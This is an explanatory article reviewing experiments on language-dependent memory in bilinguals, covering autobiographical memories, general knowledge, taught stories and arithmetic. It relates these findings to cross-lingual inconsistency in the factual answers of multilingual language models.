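# Language-dependent memory in bilinguals and what it implies for multilingual language models

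## What is language-dependent memory, and why is it compared with language models?

Language-dependent memory is the tendency to retrieve a memory more easily in the language in which it was formed. Psychologists study it in bilinguals. *Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingualism*, a 2025 encyclopedia entry by Fernandez-Duque, Standley and colleagues, gives examples from the writers' own lives. One of them, who grew up in Moldova speaking Romanian and moved to the United States at 17, easily recalls the phone number of their childhood home when asked in Romanian but struggles when asked in English. Another, who went to school in Argentina, knows the multiplication table by heart in Spanish but cannot recite it in English.

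These anecdotes have more than one possible explanation. A child who learns a phone number by saying it aloud in Romanian learns a string of Romanian words as well as the number, and a child who chants the multiplication table in Spanish at school also learns a string of Spanish words. Using English may make the fact itself harder to recall, or it may only fail to prompt the familiar sequence of sounds. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations better than recollections can, because the experimenter decides what people learn and in which language.

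Language-dependent memory has recently attracted interest outside psychology. Multilingual language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, also respond differently to the same question in different languages, and some researchers have compared this behaviour with that of bilinguals. Whether the two are alike depends on a few distinctions that memory researchers made long before such models existed.

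### Basic terms

Encoding is forming a memory, and retrieval is recalling it later. Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, a textbook chapter, places storage between them and adds that remembering can fail at any of the three stages. Someone who cannot answer a question may never have learned the answer, may have lost it since, or may still have it stored but be unable to retrieve it.

Episodic memory is memory for events one lived through, such as a particular birthday party. Semantic memory is memory for general facts, such as the capital of a country. The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed the distinction in 1972, though philosophers and students of memory disorders had long said similar things. The distinction matters here because language could affect the two kinds of memory differently. A bilingual person usually lives through an event once, in whatever language people were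 speaking, but may meet a fact repeatedly in both languages.

L1 and L2 stand for a person's first and second language, in the order they were learned. L1 is not always the stronger language, since someone who emigrates young may end up more comfortable in L2. A balanced bilingual is about equally proficient in both. Proficiency is the main reason experiments on this subject are hard to interpret, because people tend to do worse at nearly everything in a language they speak badly, and this effect is separate from language-dependent memory.

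### Available and accessible information

Information is available if it is still in a person's memory, and accessible if the person can retrieve it with the cue at hand. A cue is anything that prompts recall, such as a question, a smell, or a word on a page. Koriat (2000) gives the example of an acquaintance's name that a person cannot recall now but recalls later, which means the name was available even while it was inaccessible.

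The terms come from Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, who tested 929 high-school students. Each student heard a recorded list of 12, 24 or 48 words grouped under category names (for instance "weapons", then "bomb" and "cannon"), and had to remember the words but not the category names. At the test, half the students got a booklet with the category names in it, and the other half got numbered blank lines. The category names improved recall on all nine lists, though on one of them the gain was too small to be statistically reliable. The gap was widest for 48 words from 48 categories, where students with the category names recalled about 35 words and students without them recalled about 16.

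Both halves of the class had heard the same recording without knowing what the test would look like, so on average they must have stored the same amount. The students given blank lines had more words in memory than they could produce. When they took a second test that showed the category names, their scores rose on all but one of the lists.

Guessing "bomb" after seeing the cue "weapons" could raise a student's score, but such guesses explain little of the gain on the list Tulving and Pearlstone checked, which had the smallest reliable gain. Students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words on that list than students without cues, and 1.7 more correct words. Guessing would have made only about 0.16 of the 3.1 extra words correct.

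According to the paper, failing to recall something does not prove that it is missing from memory. Successful recall shows that the information was available, while a failure shows only that this cue did not retrieve it. The author from Moldova has not lost the phone number, because a question in Romanian retrieves it. If nobody asked in Romanian, an observer might conclude that the number was gone.

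### Encoding specificity

The standard explanation of which cues work is the encoding specificity principle, which says that a cue helps recall to the extent that the person stored it along with the memory. Tulving and Donald Thomson stated the principle in its best-known form in 1973. *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall*, a review by Wheeler and Gabbert (2017), quotes them as writing that "what is stored determines what retrieval cues are effective".

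How well a cue helps someone recall a word depends on how they took in the word in the first place. Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, tested this against the view that a strongly associated word works as a cue at any time, so that "white" should always help people recall "black" from a list. Some students studied lists of 24 words, each next to a weakly related one, such as "black" next to "train". After two such lists, they were recalling about 18 of the 24 words when the weak cues were shown again at the test. On a later list, the experimenters gave them strong cues instead, such as "white" for "black", and recall fell to between 5 and 6 words, no better than that of students who got no cue. For students who had studied the words without paired words, the same strong cues raised recall from about 11 words to between 16 and 17.

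The strictest form of the principle, that a cue works only if the person stored it with the memory, goes further than the evidence. In Thomson and Tulving's first experiment, strong cues helped somewhat even when students had studied the words with weak ones (they recalled 13.9 words, against 10.7 without cues). Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues, which is plausible, but they proposed this only after seeing the result. It is safer to say that a cue works better the more closely it matches what was stored, as Thomson (1984) later did. His view carries some weight because, by his own account, he designed the work as a student to show that Tulving was wrong.

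If people store part of the surrounding situation with a memory, bilinguals may also store the language spoken at the time, and hearing that language again may cue the memory. Marian and Neisser (2000) proposed this hypothesis and tested it on Russian-English bilinguals in *Language-dependent recall of autobiographical memories*.

However, there is reason to expect the effect to be modest, because a language is associated with a great many memories. Wheeler and Gabbert describe what psychologists call cue overload, in which a cue associated with many memories is a poor guide to any one of them. For someone who spent a whole childhood in Romanian, a question in Romanian may favour memories of childhood over those of later life, but it does little to pick out one phone number from everything else they remember from those years.

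### How to tell a language effect from a weak language

If bilinguals learn something in Spanish, their L1, and remember less of it when tested in English, the cause could be language-dependent memory. It could also be that their English is poor and they would do worse on any test in English. To tell these apart, researchers have to vary the languages of encoding and retrieval independently, in a two-by-two design. In *Language‐dependent memory in bilingual learning*, for example, Marian and Fausey (2006) taught Spanish-English bilinguals material about history, biology, chemistry and mythology in both languages before testing them.

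The table below shows invented scores, in percent correct, for three groups of bilinguals. The last column gives the match advantage, which is the average score when the lesson and test are in the same language minus the average when they are in different languages.

| Invented group | Spanish lesson, Spanish test | Spanish lesson, English test | English lesson, Spanish test | English lesson, English test | Match advantage |
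|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weaker English only | 80 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| B: crossover | 80 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| C: some of each | 80 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 5 |

The groups score the same on material from the Spanish lesson, 80 in Spanish and 60 in English, so a researcher who taught only in Spanish could not tell them apart. They differ on material from the English lesson. Group A again does worse in English, scoring 50 against 70 in Spanish. Testing this group in English therefore lowers scores by 20 points whichever language the lesson was in, and an English lesson lowers them by 10 points in both tests. Nothing in their scores suggests that memory depends on a match between the language of the lesson and the language of the test.

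Group B shows the crossover pattern, recalling each lesson best in the language it was taught in. Poor English cannot explain this, because the group recalls the English lesson better in English than in Spanish.

The match advantage picks up the difference because general weakness in a language cancels out of it. Write SS for the score with lesson and test both in Spanish, SE for a Spanish lesson with an English test, and likewise ES and EE. Then

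match advantage = (SS + EE)/2 − (SE + ES)/2.

Let an English lesson cost *l* points and an English test cost *t* points, with nothing else going on. EE carries both costs and SS neither, so the matched pair loses *l* + *t* in all. In the mismatched pair SE loses *t* and ES loses *l*, which comes to the same total, and the difference is zero. This holds however bad the English is, provided that the two costs simply add up. (Near the top or bottom of the scale they may not. A group that scores close to zero in English after either lesson has no room left to fall, and its scores can produce a match advantage that has nothing to do with memory.)

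Group C's pattern is probably common in life. Matching the languages helps these people a little, giving them a match advantage of 5 points. But they still recall the English lesson better in Spanish, 70 against 60, because working in the weaker language lowers their recall more than matching raises it. The group therefore shows a match advantage without a crossover. According to Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, this is roughly what happens when proficiency in the second language is low, and the effects of matching are strongest in balanced bilinguals.

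The same reasoning applies to language models. A model that answers every kind of question better in English than in Turkish resembles group A, and it would be a mistake to call this language-dependent memory. The resemblance to bilinguals becomes interesting only if the model answers questions about material from Turkish sources better in Turkish than in English.

### Language models and their inconsistent answers

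A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with (typically) billions of adjustable numbers, which developers train to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before. It learns facts through this training. If "France" and "Paris" appear together in many documents, training adjusts the numbers until "Paris" becomes a likely continuation of a question about the capital of France. A multilingual model is trained on text in many languages, usually in very unequal amounts and often with far more English than anything else. Such a model can learn to answer a question in Catalan in two ways. The fact may appear often in Catalan text, or training on the fact in another language may carry over. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed one mostly English model through its training and found that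 both happened, but that frequency mattered much more.

Carry-over between languages is incomplete, so a model can give different answers to translations of the same question, which is called cross-lingual inconsistency. For example, a user might ask in English where a minor composer was born and get the right town, then ask in Turkish and get a different town in an equally fluent sentence. Researchers usually look for cases like this, where the answer is right in one language and wrong in another, but two different wrong answers are also inconsistent. The wrong answer in Turkish could mean either that the model had the information and the question failed to bring it out, or that what the model learned in training was useful only for questions in English. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the information may have been available but inaccessible, though it is unclear whether terms made for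 human memory fit a language model.

Liu and colleagues compare language models unfavorably with bilingual people. They write that bilinguals typically recall information better when the languages of encoding and retrieval match, but can usually also recall a fact learned in one language in their other proficient language, "highlighting a flexibility that contrasts with the inefficiencies seen in LLMs" (large language models). This claim is a sentence in their introduction, and their experiments involved no human participants. They cite two studies for it, but one of them, by Marian and Neisser, concerned memories of personal experience, not facts. The claim may well be right, but it needs evidence about how bilinguals recall facts, from people whose proficiency in both languages has been measured.

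People would ordinarily say that the author from Moldova knows the phone number but sometimes has trouble recalling it, not that this person has two memories, one with the number and one without. This description credits the author with unified knowledge, meaning one body of information that a person or system can draw on whatever the language of the question. The comparison with language models raises the question of whether a model should be given the same credit when its recall also varies with language.

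## Do bilinguals recall different events in different languages?

Most experiments on this question use the same method. The researcher gives a prompt word, such as "house", and the participant recalls the first event from their own life that it brings to mind, whether recent or old, important or trivial. The participant gives each memory a short title and, after the last word, works out how old they were at the time of each event. With bilinguals, the researcher gives some of the words in one language and some in the other, and compares the events they recall.

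If language cues memory, someone who moved from Cuba to the United States at 28 should think of Cuba more often when the cue words are in Spanish. The method can detect this preference because participants choose the events themselves. For the same reason, it cannot show that they have forgotten anything. A person might think of a beach in Cuba on hearing the Spanish word for "sand", and of a building site in Miami on hearing the English one. They might still describe the beach easily in English if asked. Researchers also have to rely on the participants' own dates, which are bound to be rough for events fifty years ago.

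### A null result in older immigrants

Schrauf and Rubin (1998), in *Bilingual Autobiographical Memory in Older Adult Immigrants*, expected Spanish words to prompt memories of childhood and youth, and English words to prompt memories of more recent years. They tested 12 people in their sixties who had grown up in Spanish-speaking cultures, emigrated as adults, and spent at least 30 years in an English-speaking culture. Each person got 50 words in Spanish on one day and 50 in English on another, and all conversation was in that day's language.

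Contrary to the prediction, memories from the Spanish day and the English day had much the same spread over people's lives. The method was sensitive enough to detect another pattern in the same memories. These immigrants recalled unusually many events from the time when they emigrated and settled, whereas people in earlier studies had recalled unusually many from between the ages of about 10 and 30.

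### Russian and English interviews

Two years later, Marian and Neisser reported a clear effect of language in younger people. Their participants were students in the United States, aged about 22, who had emigrated from Russia at about 14. In the first experiment, the students did one interview in Russian and one in English, and recalled events in response to words in the language of the interview.

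Marian and Neisser asked which language people had been speaking at the time of each event, and sorted the memories by that language, not by date. They counted a memory as Russian if Russian "was spoken by, to, or around the participant" (quoted in Larsen, Schrauf and colleagues, 2002, *Inner speech and bilingual autobiographical memory*). By this rule, a dinner in New York with Russian-speaking parents is a Russian memory, even though it happened after the student emigrated.

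Students recalled more events from the Russian-speaking period of their lives when the interview was in Russian, and more from the English-speaking period when it was in English. Weak English alone cannot explain this crossover pattern.

The result is weaker evidence, though, than the same pattern would be in a test on two lessons, because each prompt word calls for only one memory. A student who answers a prompt with an event from Russia can't also give one from America, so a rise in Russian memories more or less guarantees a fall in English ones. The two comparisons therefore amount to a single finding.

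The students may have thought of the same events in both interviews but chosen different ones to tell. A story about a Moscow schoolyard may seem more natural to tell in Russian to a listener who presumably knows what such places are like.

The second experiment helps with this objection, although its main purpose was to separate the effect of the interview language from that of the prompt words. In the first experiment, the Russian interview came with Russian prompt words, so either could have caused the effect. The Russian word *dacha*, for example, would probably remind an emigrant of summers in Russia whatever language the interview was in. Marian and Neisser therefore varied the two independently, so that a Russian interview could include English prompt words and vice versa.

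Both the interview language and the language of the prompt words influenced what students recalled. The effect of the prompt words is hard to attribute to the listener, who spoke the same language whether the word was Russian or English. The listener could more easily explain the effect of the interview language, but that effect shows that the particular prompt words were not the only influence on recall. Having a conversation in Russian seems to favour Russian memories in general, much as returning to a familiar place might favour memories of that place.

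### Why the results differed

The two pairs of researchers may disagree because they sorted memories differently. Suppose a Spanish word reminds a 65-year-old woman of a phone call she had in Spanish with her cousin last year. Marian and Neisser would count this as a match between the language of the word and the language of the event. Schrauf and Rubin sorted memories by the person's age at the time of the event, so they would count it as a recent memory, which would weigh against their prediction. Language could therefore have cued her memories even if the events she recalled on the Spanish day were no earlier.

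This may be part of the answer, but not all of it. Esposito's 2014 dissertation, *Emerging Bilingualism*, describes a study by Matsumoto and Stanny (2006) of Japanese-English college students who had emigrated in adolescence. They too looked at how old people were at the time of the events, but found that the language of the prompt words did make a difference. Sorting by age evidently does not always hide the effect.

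Fluency could also explain the different results. Schrauf and Rubin chose people who were highly competent in both languages and had lived in English for decades, while Marian and Neisser's students had been in the United States for about seven years. Perhaps people who have used two languages for long enough can recall any part of their lives equally well in either.

Esposito tested this idea on Spanish-speaking immigrants who taught in North Carolina schools. Seventeen teachers recalled events in response to 15 Spanish words and 15 English words, answering in whichever language they liked. Their average age at the time of the events was 25.4 for Spanish words and 26.2 for English words, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. So far, these results agree with Schrauf and Rubin's.

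But the teachers' results varied with their fluency, which Esposito measured by asking how often they would choose to speak English to someone who knew both languages equally well. Teachers who would choose English less often tended to recall earlier events in response to Spanish words than to English ones, while the language of the words made no difference for those who would choose it more often. In the published version of the study, *Immigration, language proficiency, and autobiographical memories*, Esposito and Baker-Ward (2016) conclude that language-dependent recall varies with proficiency in the second language.

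The evidence for this is weak. Esposito repeated the analysis with three other measures (years of fluency in English, daily exposure to it, and how well the teachers thought they spoke it), and none of them interacted with the language of the prompt words. If fluency mattered, we would expect an interaction with at least the teachers' ratings of their own English. The measure that did interact seems closer to a preference for English than to skill in it, and with only 17 people, a single positive result could easily be due to chance.

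The explanation is also hard to reconcile with research on taught material, in which balanced bilinguals benefited most from matching languages. Esposito suggests that the effect first grows with fluency and then shrinks. People who know little English translate every prompt into Spanish, so their cue is always Spanish. People with moderate English can respond to the English word directly, so the language of the prompt begins to affect what they recall. In highly fluent people the effect disappears again, because either language gives access to all their memories. This curve could fit all the autobiographical results, but it could also fit almost any others unless researchers measure fluency and predict beforehand where on the curve their participants should fall.

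Esposito also points out that Marian and Neisser's students had to answer in the interviewer's language, which may have steered them towards periods when they mostly spoke that language. This restriction could have strengthened the effect, but it is unlikely to have created it alone, since Schrauf and Rubin also held each session entirely in one language and found no such effect.

Fluency is probably the most promising of these explanations, but nobody has properly separated it from the other differences between the groups. The older immigrants had also left home later in life and had far more years in their second language to remember. A good test would compare people who emigrated at the same age and equally long ago but differ in how well they speak the new language.

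### The language in which a memory comes

The 1998 study's second result has been easier to replicate than the effect of prompt words. Schrauf and Rubin asked participants to point out any memory that seemed to have come to them in the language they were not using that day. For example, a participant might hear an English word, recall an event inwardly in Spanish, and then describe it in English. Participants said this of about 20% of their memories. Those that came in Spanish were mostly of events before they emigrated, and those that came in English were mostly of events afterwards. The language of the prompt words had not produced this pattern.

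Schrauf and Rubin (2000), in *Internal languages of retrieval*, followed this up with eight of the same 12 people, who were now about 66 on average and had emigrated at about 28. Each person responded to 16 Spanish words on one day and 16 English words on another, about two weeks apart. They wrote a note about each memory as soon as it came to them, without having to reveal what it was about. They then said whether it had come in Spanish, English, both or neither. To explain the question, the researchers compared memories to dreams, which some bilinguals say they have in one language or the other, and sometimes in images without words.

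The table gives the share of memories in each group and the participants' average age at the time of the events.

| The memory came in | Spanish day: share | Spanish day: age at event | English day: share | English day: age at event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 59% | 28.6 | 30% | 26.9 |
| English | 21% | 52.9 | 36% | 48.2 |
| Both languages | 2% | 40.4 | 12% | 38.9 |
| No language | 18% | 37.9 | 22% | 24.6 |
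| All memories | 100% | 34.8 | 100% | 36.7 |

On either day, memories that came in English were of events over 20 years later in a participant's life than memories that came in Spanish. The language of the prompt words, which differed between the two days, changed participants' average age at the remembered events by only about two years. The language a memory came in was therefore a much better predictor of when the event happened than the language of the prompt word.

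The language of the day did influence the inner language somewhat, however, since memories came in Spanish about twice as often on the Spanish day. This should have shifted the events recalled that day towards earlier years, and perhaps it did. For memories that came in just one language, the figures give an average age at the time of the event of roughly 35 on the Spanish day and 38 or 39 on the English day. Wordless memories showed the opposite pattern, which narrowed the overall gap. Eight people are too few to support firm conclusions about either difference. But if the true effect of prompt language in people like these is only a few years, small studies would often miss it, and the null result of 1998 is weaker evidence against any effect than it first appears.

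It is harder to judge how far to trust the reports of inner language, because only the participant can observe the language in which a memory comes. Someone who has just recalled a street in Havana might infer that the memory came in Spanish because everyone on that street spoke Spanish. If participants reasoned this way, the neat division at emigration would reflect what they knew about their own lives and would be weak evidence of how they remembered them.

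Some details count against the idea that participants inferred a memory's language from where the event happened. They said that about a fifth of their memories had come without any language, though they could have used the location to name a language for every one. Memories that came in words were no more vivid or emotional than wordless ones, so participants were not just describing their clearer memories as being in words. Memories in the language not in use that day also came as quickly as those in the language of the day (about 19 seconds against 21). None of this rules out that people inferred the language from the place. Events where the language spoken was not the usual one for the place, such as a wedding in Chicago at which everyone spoke Spanish, would be more informative.

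Larsen and colleagues found the same division in 20 people who had left Poland for Denmark between 1969 and 1971. These participants were unusually suitable because they had left without planning to and started learning Danish only when they emigrated. Most had been state employees whom the Polish government blamed for the student revolt of 1968 and dismissed, and the majority were Jews whom it used as scapegoats. Ten had been about 24 when they emigrated, and ten about 34. Thirty years later, each recalled memories in response to 50 Polish words and 50 Danish words, and said after each memory whether it had come in Polish or Danish, or that they were not sure.

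In both groups, the share of memories that came in Polish was higher for the decades before emigration and fell afterwards. It fell in the third decade of life for those who had emigrated younger, and in the fourth for those who had emigrated older. Both groups had spent the same time in Denmark, so the difference between them must be related to their age at emigration. Language may not be the only cause, because, as Larsen and colleagues acknowledge, the participants changed their culture and surroundings along with their language, and an effect of any of these would show up at the same age. The fall is also consistent with people inferring a memory's language from where the event happened.

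Esposito found the same result in a third group, made up of teachers. On average, they were about 23 at the time of the events that came to them in Spanish and 32 at the time of those that came in English. This gap is smaller than the one in Schrauf and Rubin's participants, but the teachers were younger and had fewer years to remember.

When bilinguals are interviewed in one language, some of their memories come to mind in the other, though how often this happens varies a good deal. *Two Measures of Bilingualism in the Memories of Immigrants and Indigenous Minorities* compared five groups of bilinguals who all spoke Hebrew, some of them immigrants from English-, Russian- or Georgian-speaking backgrounds and others Arabic speakers. Most memories came to mind in the language of the session, but as many as 48% came in the other language.

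### Which result have later studies confirmed?

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues list four later studies as replications of the finding that matching the language of recall to the language of the event influences recall of personal memories. The studies tested Polish-Danish, Japanese-English, Spanish-English and Danish-English bilinguals. They did not all measure the same thing, so the evidence is less uniform than the list makes it look.

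The Polish-Danish study by Larsen and colleagues reported the language in which memories came, but not whether Polish words brought up more events from Poland than Danish words did. It therefore supports Schrauf and Rubin's finding about inner language, but neither supports nor weakens Marian and Neisser's. Esposito counts it among the studies that found no effect of the language of the prompt words. *Bilingual Episodic Memory* (Schrauf, Pavlenko and Dewaele, 2003) sums up the research to that point by saying that retrieval generally matches the language spoken at the time of the event, without distinguishing inner language from the language of the question. The statement is true of inner language in all the studies that asked about it, but true of the language of the question in only some of them.

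The Japanese-English study by Matsumoto and Stanny comes closest to replicating Marian and Neisser, because the language of the prompt words predicted how old people were when the events they recalled took place. The results also suggested that fluency matters. According to Esposito, students with better English were more likely to think in English when given an English word, which would be expected if weaker speakers first translated the words into Japanese.

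In the Danish-English experiment, people retrieved memories faster in response to Danish words than English ones, especially when the words were hard to picture. They may have been faster only because they understood Danish words more easily. Overall, memories came to them more often in the language of the prompt word than in the other language, as they did for Schrauf and Rubin's participants. But Danish was the more common language of recall whether the word was Danish or English. The results seem to combine two effects, one from matching the language of the prompt and one from having a stronger language.

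All of this research depends on assigning events to one language, but many events involve both. Sorokina (2025), in *Bilingual autobiographical memory*, analysed nearly 1,300 memories and found that 305 of them, almost a quarter, came from events where people had used their first and second languages together. People rated these memories as more emotionally arousing and more personally significant than memories formed in a single language, yet earlier studies had largely overlooked them. A study that classifies each of them as either Russian or English, or leaves them out, will make a bilingual life look more neatly divided by language than it was.

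Kanaya, Pezdek and Marsh (2015), in *The language dependent recall effect influences the number of items recalled*, asked 39 Spanish-English bilinguals to write down one memory from before the age of 10 and one from the last five years. They randomly assigned the bilinguals to write in Spanish or English, gave 20 monolingual English speakers the same task for comparison, and counted the items in each memory. Unlike in the other studies on the list, participants did not choose which period to recall, so language could influence only how much they remembered from each period.

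This comes closer to testing what people can retrieve, but it doesn't show that any memory is inaccessible in one of their languages. Each bilingual wrote in only one language, so nobody was asked in Spanish for details missing from an English account. The prompt-word experiments have a similar gap. To find out whether an emigrant can recall a particular afternoon in Moscow only in Russian, a researcher would have to learn about it in a Russian interview and then ask about it directly in English.

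## Does the language of a question change which facts a bilingual can give?

Facts are easier to test than personal memories, because a researcher who knows the right answer can ask for it directly. Suppose a woman can name the capital of Sichuan when asked in Mandarin but not when asked in English. Research on personal memories has little evidence of people trying to recall the same event in both languages and succeeding in only one, because participants usually choose which events to tell.

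Psychologists have tested bilinguals on general knowledge, invented stories and arithmetic, and found that the language of the question affects their answers, sometimes strongly. But the strongest effects come from questions with more than one right answer, and someone who gives one of them may also know the others.

### Questions with one right answer and questions with several

In 2007, Viorica Marian and Margarita Kaushanskaya tested the general knowledge of 20 native speakers of Mandarin. The speakers had, on average, started learning English at 11 or 12 and lived in an English-speaking country for five and a half years. They rated their spoken Mandarin at 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 5, and their spoken English at 3.35.

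Each person answered 48 questions, half in Mandarin and half in English. The researchers swapped the halves between participants, so every question came up in Mandarin for some people and in English for others.

A third of the questions had a single right answer, which people had probably learned in one language, such as the capital of Sichuan province or the mayor of Chicago. Another third had two right answers, one likely to come from each language. Participants asked to name two lovers who died because their families disapproved could say Romeo and Juliet, or Liang Shanbo and Zhu Yingtai from the Chinese legend. Those asked where and when Japan launched its initial attack in the Second World War could say Pearl Harbor in 1941, or Lugouqiao, a bridge near Beijing, in 1937. The remaining questions asked for four examples of something, such as lakes, famous actors or tourist attractions.

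The table shows how often people gave answers they had learned in each language when a question had several right answers. The last column gives the match advantage.

| Kind of question | Learned in Mandarin, asked in Mandarin | Learned in Mandarin, asked in English | Learned in English, asked in Mandarin | Learned in English, asked in English | Match advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two right answers | 72% | 49% | 28% | 51% | 23 points |
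| Four examples | 76% | 45% | 16% | 41% | 28 points |

Both rows have the crossover pattern. Marian and Kaushanskaya call these figures accuracy, but for the questions with two right answers they are shares, since the two figures for questions in Mandarin (72% and 28%) add up to 100%, as do the two for questions in English. Someone who answers "Pearl Harbor" has not failed to recall Lugouqiao. The two halves of the crossover are therefore a single finding, as with the prompt words in research on personal memories.

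The effect is still substantial, since changing the language of the question changed the source of nearly one answer in four. It also extended beyond the first answer that came to mind. When people gave four examples, answers learned in Mandarin made up 77% of first examples when the question was in Mandarin and 44% when it was in English. The gap was almost as wide for the fourth example (73% against 41%).

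The language of a question may affect which answers people choose to give, as well as which ones they remember. Someone asked in English for four tourist attractions might think of the Great Wall but assume that the questioner would rather hear about the Grand Canyon. Marian and Kaushanskaya disguised the purpose of their experiment and no participant guessed it, which makes it less likely that people were trying to produce the expected result. But participants could have suited their answers to the language without guessing the purpose.

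Culture is hard to separate from language here, because these participants had learned most of their Mandarin answers in Chinese surroundings and most of their English answers in American ones. The researchers asked about the language and the culture of each answer separately, but the two differed too rarely to compare. They point out that Matsumoto and Stanny found an effect on personal memories when only the language of the prompt words varied and the conversation stayed in one language. That is a fair reply to the claim that culture explains everything, but it doesn't establish how much of the 23 or 28 points is due to language.

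The experiment also depends on knowing the language in which people learned each answer. The researchers had to infer this from the questions and from what participants told them afterwards. A person who went to school in China could easily have first heard of Pearl Harbor in Mandarin. For the single-answer questions, Marian and Kaushanskaya reduced this risk by asking mostly about local matters in the American Midwest, such as a Chicago train line, which people were unlikely to have learned about before they emigrated.

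Matching the languages made little difference to accuracy on those single-answer questions. The effect size, on a scale from 0 to 1, is roughly the share of the variation in scores that matching explains once other influences are set aside. For accuracy, it was only 0.04 on single-answer questions, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.66 on questions with two right answers and 0.80 on questions asking for four examples.

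The averages in the paper imply that people got roughly 80% of single-answer questions right in Mandarin and about two thirds right in English. This resembles the result for the invented group A, which has weaker English.

People may have answered faster when the question was in the language in which they had learned the answer. For single answers learned in Mandarin, they took 3.7 seconds on average when asked in Mandarin and 5.6 seconds when asked in English. The difference was statistically significant in one analysis but not in a stricter one, and the participants' weaker English could also explain it.

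A better test is to compare answers by the language they were learned in. If weak English were the only cause, answers learned in English should also have come more slowly in English. When people gave four examples, their first English-learned example took about as long in English (4.2 seconds) as in Mandarin (4.3 seconds), while their first Mandarin-learned example took 8.8 seconds in English and 5.0 in Mandarin. Matching the language of the task to the language of learning most likely sped up the English-learned examples by about as much as working in English slowed them down.

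The weak result for questions with one right answer does not rule out an effect. There were only 16 such questions, so each person answered just a few in each combination of languages, and a difference of about five points would have been very hard to detect. Still, it makes sense that the result was stronger for questions with several right answers, because the language of the question can influence which of them a person gives.

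### Stories taught in both languages

Marian and Fausey knew how people had learned the answers because they taught the material themselves. They played 24 Chilean bilinguals some stories in Spanish and others in English, and asked ten questions about each story. The stories were invented, so nobody could have known the answers beforehand.

Across all 24 people, matching the languages made almost no difference. They answered 62% of the questions correctly when the story and the test were in the same language, and 60% when the languages differed.

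The effect appeared in the ten balanced bilinguals, who scored 73% with matching languages against 60% without in one comparison, and 67% against 53% in the other. Their match advantage is therefore

(73 + 67)/2 − (60 + 53)/2 = 70 − 56.5 = 13.5 points.

Each story had ten questions, so the difference is between one and two more correct answers per story. Both matched scores were higher than both mismatched scores, so this is a crossover.

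The 14 unbalanced bilinguals showed no such effect. In fact, the averages imply that they did slightly worse when the languages matched. If 24 people had an average advantage of 2 points and ten of them had an average of 13.5, the other 14 must have averaged about −6:

(24 × 2 − 10 × 13.5)/14 ≈ −6.

There is no obvious reason why matching would hurt. Poor English would not explain it, since its effect cancels out of the match advantage. The −6 is probably chance, and if chance can shift the average of 14 people by six points, it could also account for much of the 13.5 points in a group of ten.

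Splitting the participants into subgroups adds to the doubt. Researchers who find little in the whole sample and then test subgroups get a second chance to find an effect, and the usual significance tests don't account for this unless the researchers chose how to split the sample beforehand.

In 62% of the errors in this experiment, people said "I don't know" or "I don't remember". This fits the idea that the information was stored but inaccessible, though people who had never learned the fact would also say they didn't know it.

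A larger experiment found an effect in everyone, not just in balanced bilinguals. Adıgüzel, Bilgin and colleagues (2023), in *The cost of changing language context*, had 137 native Turkish speakers read fictional stories and then retell them. The participants were learning English as a second language, and each belonged to one of four groups, which covered every combination of reading in Turkish or English and recalling in Turkish or English. Those who read and recalled in the same language were more accurate, whichever language it was. The effect did not depend on how well they knew English. (Anyone using the exact scores should check a correction that the same four researchers published that year.)

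Each person in that experiment took part in only one combination, so the result compares groups of about 34 people. It is still probably the best evidence that matching matters for taught material, because the researchers controlled the languages of both reading and recall, and the finding does not rest on a subgroup.

Smaller experiments have had similar results. In a conference poster, *The Influence of Language Congruency on Narrative Recall in Bilingual Individuals*, Foureaux-Lee, Delarazan and Reagh (2025) had 21 Spanish-English bilinguals listen to eight stories, half in each language, and retell them in the same language or the other one, either immediately or 24 hours later. Changing the language affected how well people recalled the stories, and their memories seemed more vulnerable when they retold the stories in Spanish than in English.

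But some experiments have not found an effect. Vander Beken and Brysbaert (2017), in *Studying texts in a second language*, describe an experiment by Chen and Donin (1997) in which 36 Chinese-English bilinguals read a short biology text and retold it aloud. Those who read in English and recalled in Chinese did not differ reliably from those who used the same language for both. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

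Someone who reads a story in English and retells it in Turkish also has to translate as they go, and may leave out a detail because they can't quickly find the Turkish words for it. Unlike weakness in English, this affects only the mismatched scores, so it doesn't cancel out when the match advantage is calculated. A match advantage in retelling may therefore reflect the difficulty of translating rather than the difficulty of recalling the details.

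### Exact numbers

Spelke and Tsivkin tried to separate these two possibilities with arithmetic. People who move to another country often keep counting and adding in their first language, even after they speak the second one better. They may have stored sums in the language of their schooling, or they may have stored them without any language and lose time only in understanding the number words in the question and putting the answer into words.

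In the first of three experiments in *Language and number*, Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) taught eight Russian-English bilingual students new arithmetic. The students had started learning English at about 15 and had been in the United States for just under four years on average. Some problems called for an exact answer, such as the sum of fifty-four and forty-eight, and others called for an estimate, such as the approximate cube root of twenty-nine. The numbers were written as words, and students pressed a key to choose between two answers on the screen, so they did not have to put an answer into words.

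The students practised some sets of problems in Russian and others in English, with six repetitions of each problem. Then they took a test on all of them in both languages. Half the problems used numbers that also came up during training in the other language, so the students practised reading those number words in both languages. If slow reading of the words were the only difficulty, this practice should have removed it.

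Students retrieved exact answers more effectively in the language they had practised them in, but did equally well with estimates in either language. Estimates involve number words too, so difficulty with the words cannot easily explain why the language mattered only for exact answers. Spelke and Tsivkin conclude that people represent large exact numbers partly in the language they learned them in, and approximate amounts in a way that does not depend on language and that other animals share.

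Eight people is a very small sample, but Spelke and Tsivkin reported the same contrast between exact and approximate answers in a second experiment. In a third, they taught made-up history and geography lessons containing both numbers and other facts. Again, students retrieved exact numbers more effectively in the language of the lesson, but they retrieved the non-numerical facts equally well in both languages. A hypothetical student who learned about a battle in Russian might recall its date faster in Russian but recall who won equally fast in either language.

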